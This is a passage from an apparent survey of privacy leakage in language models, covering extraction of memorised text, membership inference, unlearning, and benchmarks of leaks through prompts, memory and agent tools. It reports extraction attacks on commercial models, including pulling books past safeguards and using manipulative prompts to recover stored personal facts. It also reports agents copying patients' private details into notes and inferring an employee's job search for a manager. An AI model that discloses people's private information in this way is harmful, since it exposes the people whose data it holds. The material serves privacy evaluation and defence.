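Longer prefixes can raise the extraction rate for the same model. GPT-J completed 33% of the repeated passages in Carlini and colleagues' sample when given 50-token prefixes and 65% when given 450-token prefixes. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

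Long prefixes help an audit extract more memorized text, just as a longer prompt got more digits of π out of GPT-2, but they assume an attacker who already has a lot of the text. Someone who needs 800 tokens of Anna's file to obtain the next 50 is a smaller threat than someone who needs only her name. An extraction rate is therefore incomplete without the prefix length, which shows how much the attacker had to know.

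A match on a short suffix may be a coincidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training. When a match needed ten tokens, the greedy test flagged 7.54% of the training passages. It also flagged 1.84% of the later passages, which are false positives, so about 24% of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. When a match needed 50 tokens, the test flagged 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the later ones.

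The ten-token test suggests ten times as much memorization as the 50-token test, but it is weaker evidence. When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy answers and subtracted a false positive rate set at about 0.1%, they found memorization in 1.06% of passages with ten-token suffixes and 2.64% of those with 50-token suffixes.

The two groups of articles come from different years, and this kind of difference made several membership benchmarks unreliable. If newer topics are harder for the model to predict, the true share of false positives among the short matches is above 24%. This matters less for 50-token matches because the model almost never produces them by prediction alone.

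The same comparison identifies prompts that contain the answer. If a prompt says "repeat after me" and includes a passage, a chatbot that follows the instruction will reproduce the passage perfectly, whether it comes from the training data or was written yesterday. The success rates are equal in the two cases, so the test does not measure memorization.

To test a single book, the researchers compared it with a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. The probability of the newer book's most probable passage was the threshold for the older book. They first removed quotations from older works from the newer books. For example, the *Hunger Games* novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely seen elsewhere.

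For Llama 3.1 70B, the minimum probability at which a passage counted as memorized was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But even at a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of seeing a passage once, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 tries for each passage, a user could extract 12.3% of the book verbatim, or at least 18.7% if up to five edits are allowed.

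Cooper and colleagues therefore want evaluators to call a passage extractable only if it exceeds the threshold and someone could realistically get the model to produce it. The threshold is based on one comparison book, so its false positive rate is unknown. For authors who have died, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, there may be no suitable book because they will not write new ones. Evaluators can then use other fiction the model has not seen, but this makes the claim less precise.

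### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private and add safeguards against copying, so outsiders often can't compute p_z and have to judge the model's output instead. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. It measured how much of each book a model reproduced, in order, in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words. Ignoring shorter matches helps exclude coincidental ones but can miss scattered copying.

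They tried 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. These were the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

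A novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, yielded no extracted text. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because the settings differed between models and each figure comes from a single run. Most of the books were also known to be heavily memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, so they are not a representative sample of books in general.

A low figure also doesn't show that a model has memorized little. GPT-4.1 reached the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue. The 4.0% measures what the researchers could extract from the product, and the weights may hold much more of the book.

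## Does leakage at one level predict leakage at the next?

Extracting most of a novel from a model shows that the novel was in the training data, which makes a membership test unnecessary. But a model that passes a membership test may still leak at the other three levels, up to verbatim text, so evaluators still need to run the other tests.

Logic alone only partly answers this question. An attack that outputs real training records also shows that each one was in the training data, provided that someone can verify the records. A correct guess isn't enough to show membership, because a model can produce the right diagnosis for Anna Brandt without having trained on her file, as Stibbe and colleagues' depression experiment showed. If the model reproduced her doctor's note in full, that would show that the note was in the training data, though perhaps as a copy in someone else's file.

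Going from membership to text is harder. The insurer who tests Anna's file for membership already has the file, and a positive result doesn't give a stranger a way to obtain it.

### Testing every possible record

An attacker without any files could still write down every record that might exist, test each one, and keep those that the test labels as members. Amnon Levi and Yuval Dagan prove in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that this works if the test makes few enough mistakes. For a training set of n records, the attack has three steps:

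1. The attacker draws up a list of n²/δ candidate records, where δ is a small number that controls the chance of failure.
2. The training data consist of n random picks from the list, which is long enough that the same record rarely comes up twice.
3. The attacker gets the trained model, runs the membership test on every candidate, and keeps the ones it flags.

With 1,000 training records and a δ of 1%, the list has 100 million candidates. Ignoring constant factors, the test needs a false positive rate of δ²/n², or one in 10 billion, which gives an average of 0.01 false alarms across the list. If the test also finds 10% of the members, the attacker gets about 100 real training records and almost certainly nothing else.

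Real membership tests are far less precise than this. Researchers often report results at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which they consider strict. At that rate, the search would flag about 100,000 wrong records along with the 100 right ones.

The proof also assumes an attacker with many advantages. The attacker designs the data distribution, can choose a different one for each learning algorithm, and knows the parameter that generated it. The attacker's list includes every training record. In the one type of learning problem that Levi and Dagan analyse in detail, they show that the attack still works if the attacker has samples from the distribution instead of the parameter.

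They also prove that, with the usual amount of training data, the attacker must be able to choose a distribution to suit the algorithm. If everyone knew the distribution in advance, a learning algorithm could prepare a good answer, check that the training data fit the distribution, and then output that answer, which would be accurate and reveal almost nothing about the individual records.

For that type of problem, they prove that any algorithm accurate on every distribution must expose many of its training records on at least one distribution. The proof requires each record to have an enormous number of attributes, growing roughly as the eighth power of the number of records. The result rules out a general guarantee that accurate learning never allows reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the hospital's model is vulnerable.

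### Members that nobody could extract

The most thorough experiment on membership in language models identified many training members but found no extractable text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used these models to run LiRA, which compares models trained with and without a record, on up to 100 million texts from C4, a collection of web pages. Earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000.

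They first imitated typical training, in which the model goes through the data once and larger models get more data. The AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters, at 0.699, and was only 0.553 for the largest. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%.

The attack did better when a model was trained on the same texts repeatedly. For a model with 44 million parameters, replacing one pass over the full data with two passes over half of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

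Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the texts most exposed to the membership attack were also extractable. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for a 140-million-parameter model trained in a single pass. Of these, 713 were members, whereas random guessing would have found about 500. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. None of the texts was practically extractable. Even the easiest had a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per try, so a user would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens.

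The two attacks can disagree this much because a membership test looks for a change in probability, while extraction works only if the probability itself is high. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a 20% chance if it was trained without the passage and 25% if it was trained with it. Training on the passage makes it about 70,000 times as likely, which a membership test might well detect, but the model's chance of generating it is still less than one in 10³⁰.

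Even the membership findings may be unreliable for a particular record. In the final version of *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, researchers trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same texts, changing only the order. The attack's AUC stayed close to 0.75 across the copies, but its decisions about individual texts varied. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its decisions on about 15% of the correctly identified members were no more consistent across the copies than coin flips. One reason may be that texts a model processes late in training tend to be easier to identify, so a record's exposure depends partly on its place in the training order.

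### Leaks behind an unremarkable average

Victor Maricato's *Leak It* found the reverse pattern. Adding signals from the output of Pythia models did not significantly improve a text-only membership classifier, but the same models reproduced many people's contact details.

Maricato collected 500 documents from the Pile, 300 containing an email address and 200 a phone number. He gave each model the text just before the address or number and generated 32 continuations. He repeated the test with the opening of an unrelated document to rule out details that a model writes in any context. A document counted as leaked only if its exact address or number appeared after its own text but not after the unrelated text.

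The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model leaked 83 of the 500 (16.6%) by this rule. It reproduced about 80 of the email addresses, but the control removed 16. The final rates were 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers.

Maricato's claim that each of the 83 leaks is attributable to a specific document is a little too strong. Comparing against an unrelated opening rules out details that the model produces after any opening, but not email addresses that it guesses from a name in the right opening. An address may also appear in several documents, so the model could have learned it from another one. Running the same test on documents outside the training data would show how many matches are lucky guesses. The phone numbers are better evidence, because the model can't guess them from a name.

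Maricato ran the membership comparison and the contact-detail test on different sets of documents. The results show that a poor average on one test can coexist with serious leaks on another, but they don't show that the 83 documents would pass a strong membership test.

Above membership, too, leakage at one level may not predict leakage at another. Maricato measured how much of a document's continuation a model could recover, both for documents in the training data and for others. For code, the best of the samples recovered 71% of the short word sequences in the training documents and 27% in the others. For Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, the difference was at most about 1.4 percentage points. Yet the models did reproduce contact details from ordinary prose, which a test of only long prose passages would have missed. The smallest model did so in 4.0% of documents and the largest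 in 12.1%.

### How both results can be true

Much of the difference between the two studies may come from the length of the text the model had to produce. A model that practically never completes a long passage can still reveal a phone number. The easiest passage in Hayes and colleagues' experiment had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being produced over 50 tokens, or about 79% per token. If a model gave each token of a ten-token phone number that same probability, it would produce the number about once in ten tries. Someone who tried 32 times, as Maricato did, would have a 97% chance of seeing it.

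Model size matters too. Maricato's largest model had about 50 times as many parameters as the one in the extraction test by Hayes and colleagues. The share of documents that leaked rose steadily with size:

| Pythia model | Documents whose exact detail leaked |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 5.6% |
| 1 billion | 8.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 12.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 16.6% |

These models all trained on the same data. When Hayes and colleagues kept the data fixed, larger models also became more exposed to the membership attack. The trend disappeared when they gave larger models more data, so any comparison between models has to account for the amount of training data.

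Repetition can make text easier to extract while hiding it from a membership test. Suppose the hospital's data contain 100 copies of a form letter. When LiRA tests one copy, it compares models trained on all 100 with models trained on the other 99. The two sets of models will be almost identical, so the test finds nothing, even though all of them may be able to reproduce the letter. If the second set is instead trained on none of the copies, repetition strengthens the membership signal, as it did when Hayes and colleagues trained on the same texts twice. A membership score therefore means little unless the evaluator knows whether duplicates remained in the reference models' training data.

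Repetition probably contributed to Maricato's results, since code is the most heavily duplicated material in the Pile and leaked about three times as often as prose. But removing near-duplicate documents did not measurably reduce leakage. The 2.8-billion-parameter model leaked 12.8% of the documents after ordinary training and 14.0% after training on a deduplicated collection. The test was too small to detect a modest improvement, and the model trained on deduplicated data went through its smaller collection about one and a half times, which may have offset any benefit.

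The number of samples matters most when the attacker has little context. In Maricato's recovery test, it took about eight samples to show most of the effect with a 16-token opening, but only one with a 64-token opening.

### Removing one kind of leak and leaving another

The clearest evidence that leakage at different levels can change independently comes from attempts to remove data from a trained model. An author might ask a developer to delete a book, or a patient might ask a hospital to delete a file. Retraining without the data is usually too expensive, so researchers try to adjust the existing model until it behaves as if they had retrained it, which is called machine unlearning.

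Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on BBC news articles, then tried to make it forget some of them. They measured three kinds of leakage:

- The text score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the model continues an article from its opening words.
- The knowledge score, from 0 to 100, measures how well it answers questions about the facts in the articles.
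- The membership score compares the AUC of a membership test with the AUC for a model retrained without the articles. Zero means that the two are the same, and a large positive or negative score means that the test can still tell the deleted articles from unseen ones.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Text | Knowledge | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 |
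| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 |
| Negative preference optimization, with extra training on articles to keep | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |

The retrained model is the baseline because it never trained on the articles. It still scores 20.8 for text and 33.1 for knowledge because some words and answers are easy to guess.

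Negative preference optimization trains the model to give the unwanted articles a low probability. It almost eliminated verbatim copying, but the model still answered questions about the articles much better than the retrained model did. An evaluator who tested only for copied text would have missed this remaining leakage.

The membership score shows a different problem, which is that unlearning went too far. Before unlearning, the model gave the deleted articles much higher probability than unseen ones, and afterwards it gave them much lower probability. The AUC went from about 0 to about 0.97. Either extreme separates the two groups almost perfectly, so an attacker can recognise the deleted articles by their suspiciously low probability. The Who's Harry Potter method had the same problem, even though its text score was close to that of the retrained model. If a patient had asked a depression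 clinic to delete her file, this could reveal that she had been a patient there.

Gradient ascent, which runs the usual training in reverse on the unwanted articles, seems to succeed at all three levels because it destroyed the model. The model also scored zero on questions about the articles it was supposed to remember.

Newer methods do better. *GROM* (2026) reports a membership score of −3.80 on the news articles with its own method, compared with more than 100 for two older ones. But a score near zero shows only that one test, Min-K%, fails to detect the deleted articles, and a stronger test might still find them. *EvoMU* (2026) also cautions that Min-K% results can vary widely with the choice of texts.

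Min-K% was close to guessing on a clean benchmark of ordinary training data, yet it separated these articles almost perfectly before unlearning, probably because the model had just been fine-tuned on a fairly small collection. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly strong result. Its attack on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on news found 83% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on its patients' notes should therefore not be reassured by the weak results of membership attacks on pre-training data.

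### Can membership tests help with extraction?

A membership test might help an attacker decide which of a model's outputs are real training text, even where membership doesn't predict extraction. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tried this with 1,000 passages from the Pile in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They gave a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 candidates for the next 50, and used various scores to pick the candidate most likely to match the original.

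The simplest score, the probability the model gives to each candidate, picked the exact original for 50.8% of the passages. The best of ten other scores, most from published membership attacks, reached 51.0%. Results were similar for models of other sizes. The attacks add so little here because most of them are built from the model's probabilities.

Each 100-token passage appeared only once in the training data, so a model doesn't need exact repetition to reproduce a passage. The 51% is far from typical, though, because the benchmark was built from passages chosen for being fairly easy to extract.

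Membership scores were more useful for predicting whether the top candidate was correct. The best score reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on how the researchers generated the candidates, and the model's own probability reached 0.83 to 0.88. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, a classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.64, so most of this signal came from the model.

These AUCs are much higher than those of Hayes and colleagues, but the task was easier. The wrong answers were the model's own failed attempts to continue a passage, not real texts that the developer had left out of training. A model is often less confident in a failed attempt than in a passage it has memorized, so the score can separate the two even if it can't detect membership in general.

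Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails and tried to extract phone numbers. From the Llama 3.2 model, they extracted 33.5% of the numbers in emails that appeared once in the data and 73.6% of those in emails that appeared five times. For the Qwen 2.5 model, the figures were 44.8% and 94.4%. The model's own probability distinguished right numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 in both cases. An attacker can therefore often get a phone number from a fine-tuned model and have a good idea of whether it is real.

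### Does extraction inherit the weaknesses of membership tests?

Domingo-Ferrer doubts that reconstruction is much of a threat in practice. He argues that to reconstruct a record, an attacker has to try possible values and run a membership test on each. A record with 64 or more bits of uncertainty would take as long to find as a cryptographic key of that length, and each test with an attack like LiRA requires training several models. Testing every possibility is infeasible for free text or images.

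An attacker who reconstructs data in some other way cannot objectively tell whether the result is genuine. A membership test could help, but the reconstruction would then be subject to that test's weaknesses, including the possibility that the matching record belongs to someone else.

The argument about computing effort is a good answer to anyone who thinks Levi and Dagan's search is a practical attack. It doesn't apply to extraction from language models, because the model generates the candidates, and success depends on the probability it gives the right answer rather than on the number of wrong ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10²²⁵ possible passages of 50 tokens, but a user who typed the opening of the *Gatsby* passage in the last section would get the exact continuation about once in seven tries.

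Plausible deniability also weakens as the attacker recovers more. If the model reproduces a long note containing Anna's name and phone number, she can hardly claim it is about someone else.

Verification is a more serious problem. In Al Sahili and colleagues' test, about 508 of the 1,000 top candidates were correct. An attacker using the best score at a 5% false positive rate would keep about 208 correct candidates and 25 wrong ones, so 89% of the kept text would be genuine. But if only 50 candidates had been correct, the same cut-off would keep about 20 correct ones and 48 wrong ones. An attacker who extracts text from a typical model may therefore end up with mostly invented passages.

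Sometimes the attacker can check in other ways, for example by calling the phone number or searching for the passage online. A doctor's note is harder to check because the original is private, but the hospital's own auditor can compare every output with the patients' files.

Domingo-Ferrer's search also becomes practical when there are few possible answers. He describes an attacker who already knows the rest of a patient's record and tests one version of it for each possible disease. With 50 diseases, that takes 50 membership tests, and at a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one search in 20 would flag a wrong disease. A good membership test could therefore reveal Anna's diagnosis to someone who could not extract her doctor's note.

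## How do benchmarks grade leakage from prompts, memory and tools?

A model can also leak information it never trained on. If the hospital gives an AI assistant Anna Brandt's file and asks it to book her an appointment, the file becomes part of the prompt, and anything in it can end up in the answer. Many assistants save facts from earlier conversations in a long-term memory. An agent, which is an assistant that carries out tasks by calling other programs (tools), may copy those facts into emails, support tickets or payment forms.

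Graded scoring is more developed for leakage from prompts, memory and tools than for leakage from training data, probably because the evaluator controls the secret. The evaluator can invent a patient, decide who may learn what, and compare the assistant's output with those rules. Researchers don't have to work out whether the model memorized a fact or guessed it from other people's records, so they have been able to ask how much leaked, how sensitive it was and where it went.

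### How much detail is too much?

Privacy rules often allow a rough answer. A hospital might let its assistant mention which country a patient comes from, but not the state or city. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tests whether models keep to such limits. The researchers arranged places in a tree, from continents down to countries, states and cities, and built similar trees for age, ethnicity and occupation. Each test gives the model an invented person's profile, a task such as writing a short introduction, and a limit on detail. If the person comes from San Francisco and the limit is the country, the grades look like this:

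| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| "based in the United States" | Within the limit |
| "from California" | Too detailed, but short of the exact value |
| "from San Francisco" | Exact value disclosed |

If the limit were the state, "from California" would be acceptable.

Across eleven models, 10% of the answers that could have broken the limit did so, and 62% of those violations did not reveal the exact value. A test that checked only for the exact value, such as San Francisco, would have missed that 62%. When Fujita and colleagues sorted the violations by wording, 10% contained the private value itself, 7% paraphrased it, and 82% gave facts from which a reader could work it out. One model, told not to reveal anything about a special-education teacher's occupation, wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs".

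The violation rate averaged 10% but varied widely between tasks. Under a complete ban on mentioning occupation, the rate was 0.2% for recommending productivity habits and 68.7% for describing the person's professional background. The second task requires the banned information, and the models rarely pointed out the conflict.

An answer can also stay within the limit but include information it doesn't need. When the researchers asked for advice on matters such as hiring and loans, 24% of answers revealed the person's age or ethnicity, although the advice required neither. The researchers count this separately as "unnecessary exposure".

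The trees measure detail, not harm or the risk of identifying someone. A rare occupation narrows down who a person might be far more than a common one, but naming either gets the same grade.

### Admitting that a fact exists

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) examines what assistants remember. In June and July 2026, the researchers created accounts for two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They mentioned 83 facts about each person in conversation, then started new conversations and tried to get the facts back. They gave each response one of four labels:

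- The assistant does not reveal the fact or confirm that it has it.
- The assistant admits that it has stored the fact but does not reveal it.
- The assistant reveals the fact.
- The assistant states a wrong value.

The paper's leakage rate counts only responses that reveal the fact, but admitting that the assistant knows it can also do harm. Suppose someone borrows Anna's phone and asks her assistant when she was treated for addiction. If it replies that it remembers the date but can't share it, the person learns that she was treated. Membership in a disease registry is similar, because being listed is itself the secret. A wrong value is not a leak, though it can still do harm.

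The researchers then deleted the conversations and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still revealed some facts, with average leakage rates ranging from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. Jarin and colleagues chose unusual values for the facts, so an assistant is unlikely to guess a rare illness, but it could more easily guess someone's relationship status. Asking a brand-new account the same questions would show how often assistants guess correctly.

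A label also depends on which prompt the evaluator uses. Copilot denied storing one user's date of birth when the researchers asked directly, but revealed it when given a more manipulative prompt. A "no leak" result therefore applies only to the prompts the evaluator tried.

In another test, Gemini could send emails on the user's behalf. It revealed the fact in question to an outside recipient 31.9% of the time, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once. The rate for identifiers, such as passport and phone numbers, was only about 10%, but Gemini also disclosed a miscarriage and heavy drinking with blackouts. It seems to protect the details that are easiest to recognise as private better than some of those that people would most want to hide.

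### Counting facts

A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish an answer that leaks one sensitive fact from an answer that leaks ten. *MEDPRIV-BENCH* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both the share of answers that leak at least one sensitive fact and the share of all the sensitive facts that leak.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and each answer could leak four facts. If every answer leaks one fact, 100% of the answers leak something, and 25% of the facts leak. If five answers leak all four facts and the other five leak nothing, both rates are 50%. Which pattern looks worse depends on whether we count answers or facts.

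To build the benchmark, the researchers added invented facts, such as suicidal thoughts or living in a car, to published medical case reports. They then wrote medical questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. When they told Gemini 3 Flash to protect the patient's privacy, the share of leaking answers fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 93.2%. Leakage of details that could help identify the patient fell much more, from 77.3% to 18.6%, while leakage of mental health facts fell only from 99.4% to 96.7%.

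Limiting GPT-5-nano to 100 words per answer cut the share of leaking answers from 54.6% to 14.8% and lowered its usefulness score only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5.

These rates ignore who receives the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the answer describes a patient's depression and housing problems to that same patient, which is a leak only if somebody else reads it. The patient's doctor may also need those facts to give good care.

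### Weighting facts by sensitivity

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the recipient into account. It gives an agent a multi-step task, such as registering a patient, taking payment and handing the case to another team. For every fact and every tool, the benchmark specifies whether the tool needs the fact. The clinical records tool needs the patient's symptoms, for example, but the payment tool doesn't.

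The plain leakage rate is the share of opportunities for a forbidden disclosure that the agent took. The severity-weighted rate gives more weight to sensitive facts:

plain rate = Σ d / N

severity-weighted rate = Σ (w · d) / Σ w

Both sums run over all N combinations of a tool call and a fact that the tool should not receive. The value of d is 1 if the agent sent the fact and 0 if it didn't, and w is the fact's severity weight.

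Suppose two agents each write one note to the hospital's administrative team, which needs none of the four facts below. The weights are invented:

| Fact | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6 | sent | not sent |
| Insurance type | 2 | not sent | sent |
| Phone number | 1 | not sent | sent |
| Appointment time | 1 | not sent | not sent |
| **Plain rate** | | **25%** | **50%** |
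| **Severity-weighted rate** | | **60%** | **30%** |

Agent A leaks half as many facts as Agent B, but its weighted rate is twice as high.

The weights made little difference for the nine agents that Hu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent's weighted and plain rates differed by less than 2.5 percentage points. On the tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, weighting only swapped the agents in second and third place. The weighted rate was almost always slightly higher, so the agents were a little more likely to leak sensitive facts than harmless ones. The gap was wider in medical tasks, where the plain rate was 33% and the weighted rate 38%.

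Leakage rates also varied by destination. Agents disclosed forbidden information in 51% of the cases where they had the opportunity when writing support tickets, and in 35% when handing a case to another team. In one test, GPT-5.5 completed all the steps of a patient's hospital visit, then copied the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and part of a card number into a note for administrators. A hospital could act on that finding by restricting what agents write in such notes, but it could not tell from an overall rate where to start.

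### Leaks that the user never sees

An evaluator who reads only the final answer would miss that note. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often this happens when agents work together. They ran 1,000 scenarios on five models released in 2024. In each, one agent coordinated the task and another carried out part of it. The final answer contained information it shouldn't have in 27.2% of runs, and the messages between agents did in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer contained no such information but the messages or the agents' shared memory did.

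A defence can look almost perfect if the test measures leakage only in final answers. In a smaller set of scenarios, a filter on final answers cut leakage in those answers from 48% to 1%, but leakage in messages and memory stayed at 31%.

The detection method mattered as much as where the researchers looked. In a test set of 1,000 pieces of text, searching for planted markers and familiar patterns, such as social security numbers, found 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model that could recognise paraphrases raised this to 93%. Agents often reworded what they leaked, for instance by writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnostic code.

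El Yagoubi and colleagues count an unnecessary fact in an internal message as a leak even if no outsider reads it. They argue that the messages may be logged or stolen, but they distinguish this kind of leakage from actual harm. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive facts, of which the task required three. Their rates don't show how much leaked, because a message with one unnecessary phone number counts the same as one with a patient's entire record.

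An agent can leak sensitive information by combining details that reveal little on their own. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an employee's expense report. It finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact entry showing that the lunch guest is a recruiter for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and says so in a report to the employee's manager.

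The researchers built 1,000 cases of this kind and tested six models, which completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. A filter that searches the source material for secrets can't find this conclusion because the model infers it, as a model can infer someone's location from their writing.

### Who decides how bad a leak is?

The quality of a severity-weighted rate depends on its weights, but the benchmarks provide little information about where these come from. Hu and colleagues give the formula but don't report the weights or who chose them. They did check the rules on which tool may receive which fact. Two people independently relabelled about 22,000 combinations and agreed on 93% of them. This is good evidence that people can agree on whether a disclosure is necessary, but it doesn't show that they would agree on how serious it is.

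AgentLeak publishes its severity weights for leaked facts. A social security number or a diagnosis counts as 1.0, a credit card number as 0.95, a salary as 0.8, and an email address or phone number as 0.5. Experts reviewed which facts each task required, how well the software detected leaks, and a sample of the results, but the paper doesn't mention a review of the weights. It also doesn't report a weighted score, because the researchers recorded only whether each channel leaked, not which facts it leaked. An evaluator who wants to weight leaks by severity has to record each leaked fact from the start.

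Qiao and colleagues sort their cases into three tiers of potential harm, "elevated", "high" and "critical", using a rubric that a model helps to apply. Tiers require less precision than numerical weights, since nobody has to decide whether a diagnosis is exactly twice as sensitive as a phone number, but someone still has to set the boundaries between tiers.

PDC-Bench avoids the problem by grading each answer against a limit set in advance. The hospital, or Anna herself, can decide that revealing her country is acceptable but revealing her city is not, without rating how harmful each would be. The drawback is that the benchmark provides no way to tell whether revealing her city is worse than revealing her age.

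Combining several rates into one score adds another set of weights. ToolPrivacyBench averages five leakage rates into an index, and the ranking of agents stayed similar when the researchers tried other weightings, possibly because the five rates overlap heavily. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found that averaging two different kinds of safety test produced a ranking almost unrelated to how models handled new harmful prompts.

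### Can a model judge the leaks?

The benchmarks produce far too much text for people to read, so other models do most of the grading. Jarin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1, against 500 responses that two people had labelled, and it was right 99% of the time. The task was fairly easy, because GPT-4.1 was given the correct value and mostly had to check whether the response contained it.

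Judging how much detail an answer reveals is harder. Fujita and colleagues used two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed in 83% of cases. GPT-4o matched human labels 87% of the time and Claude 82%. These figures overstate how well the judges perform, because most answers break no limit. On a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, the judges scored only 57 and 62, though this was still better than searching for the exact value, which scored 29.

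The choice of judge changed the results. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 5 raised the overall violation rate from 10% to 13.7% and lowered the share of violations that revealed less than the exact value from 62% to about 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the third-lowest violation rate of the eleven models when GPT-4o was the judge but the second-highest when Claude Sonnet 5 was, so a developer looking for the safest model could choose differently depending on the judge.

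Guan and colleagues found similar problems with a small model that they had trained to detect leaked medical facts. They compared it with human reviewers on 50 answers from each of seven models. These are the shares of leaking answers for four of them:

| Model | According to the automatic judge | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 28% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62% | 38% |
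| Qwen 3.6 | 80% | 41% |

People found almost no difference between these models, but GPT-5-nano looked by far the safest in the judge's results. GPT-5-nano wrote the longest answers, and the judge, which reads long texts in pieces, may have missed facts spread across several pieces. Over all seven models, the judge marked 63.7% of answers as leaking, while people marked 47.3%. The researchers value the judge because it misses few leaks, but it caught only 58% of GPT-5-nano's. Human judgments are imperfect too, since two reviewers agreed on only 85% of the answers.

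False alarms will matter more as models improve and leak less. AgentLeak's full detection method finds 93% of leaks and wrongly flags 4.8% of clean text. If half of all messages leak, about 95% of the flagged messages are real leaks. If only 2% leak, the method flags about 6.6% of messages, and fewer than three in ten of those are real leaks. A hospital with a fairly safe assistant would therefore need people to check the flagged messages before it could trust the measured leak rate, let alone a severity grade.

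## Can the levels be put on one severity scale?

The four levels of leakage don't measure how harmful a leak is. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model only on its own patients' files. As with the depression registry, confirming that Anna Brandt's file was in the training data reveals her diagnosis. *Identifying Privacy Risks*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, warns of the same problem with HIV clinical trials. A model that recites "Humpty Dumpty" word for word leaks at the text level but harms nobody.

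A severity scale therefore has to take account of the data as well as the level. Microsoft, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), introduced a scheme that does this for security flaws in its AI products. These are the grades that Microsoft gives to leaks of training data, on a scale that runs from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical:

| What an attacker can do | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
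|---|---|---|---|
| Infer membership | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Infer a sensitive attribute | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Reconstruct a record | Important | Moderate | Low |

The table ranks inferring membership in confidential data above reconstructing a public record, but it underrates the HIV clinic's leak. It grades membership as Moderate and an inferred diagnosis as Important, even though learning that someone is in the clinic's data reveals the same diagnosis.

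### What makes one leak worse than another?

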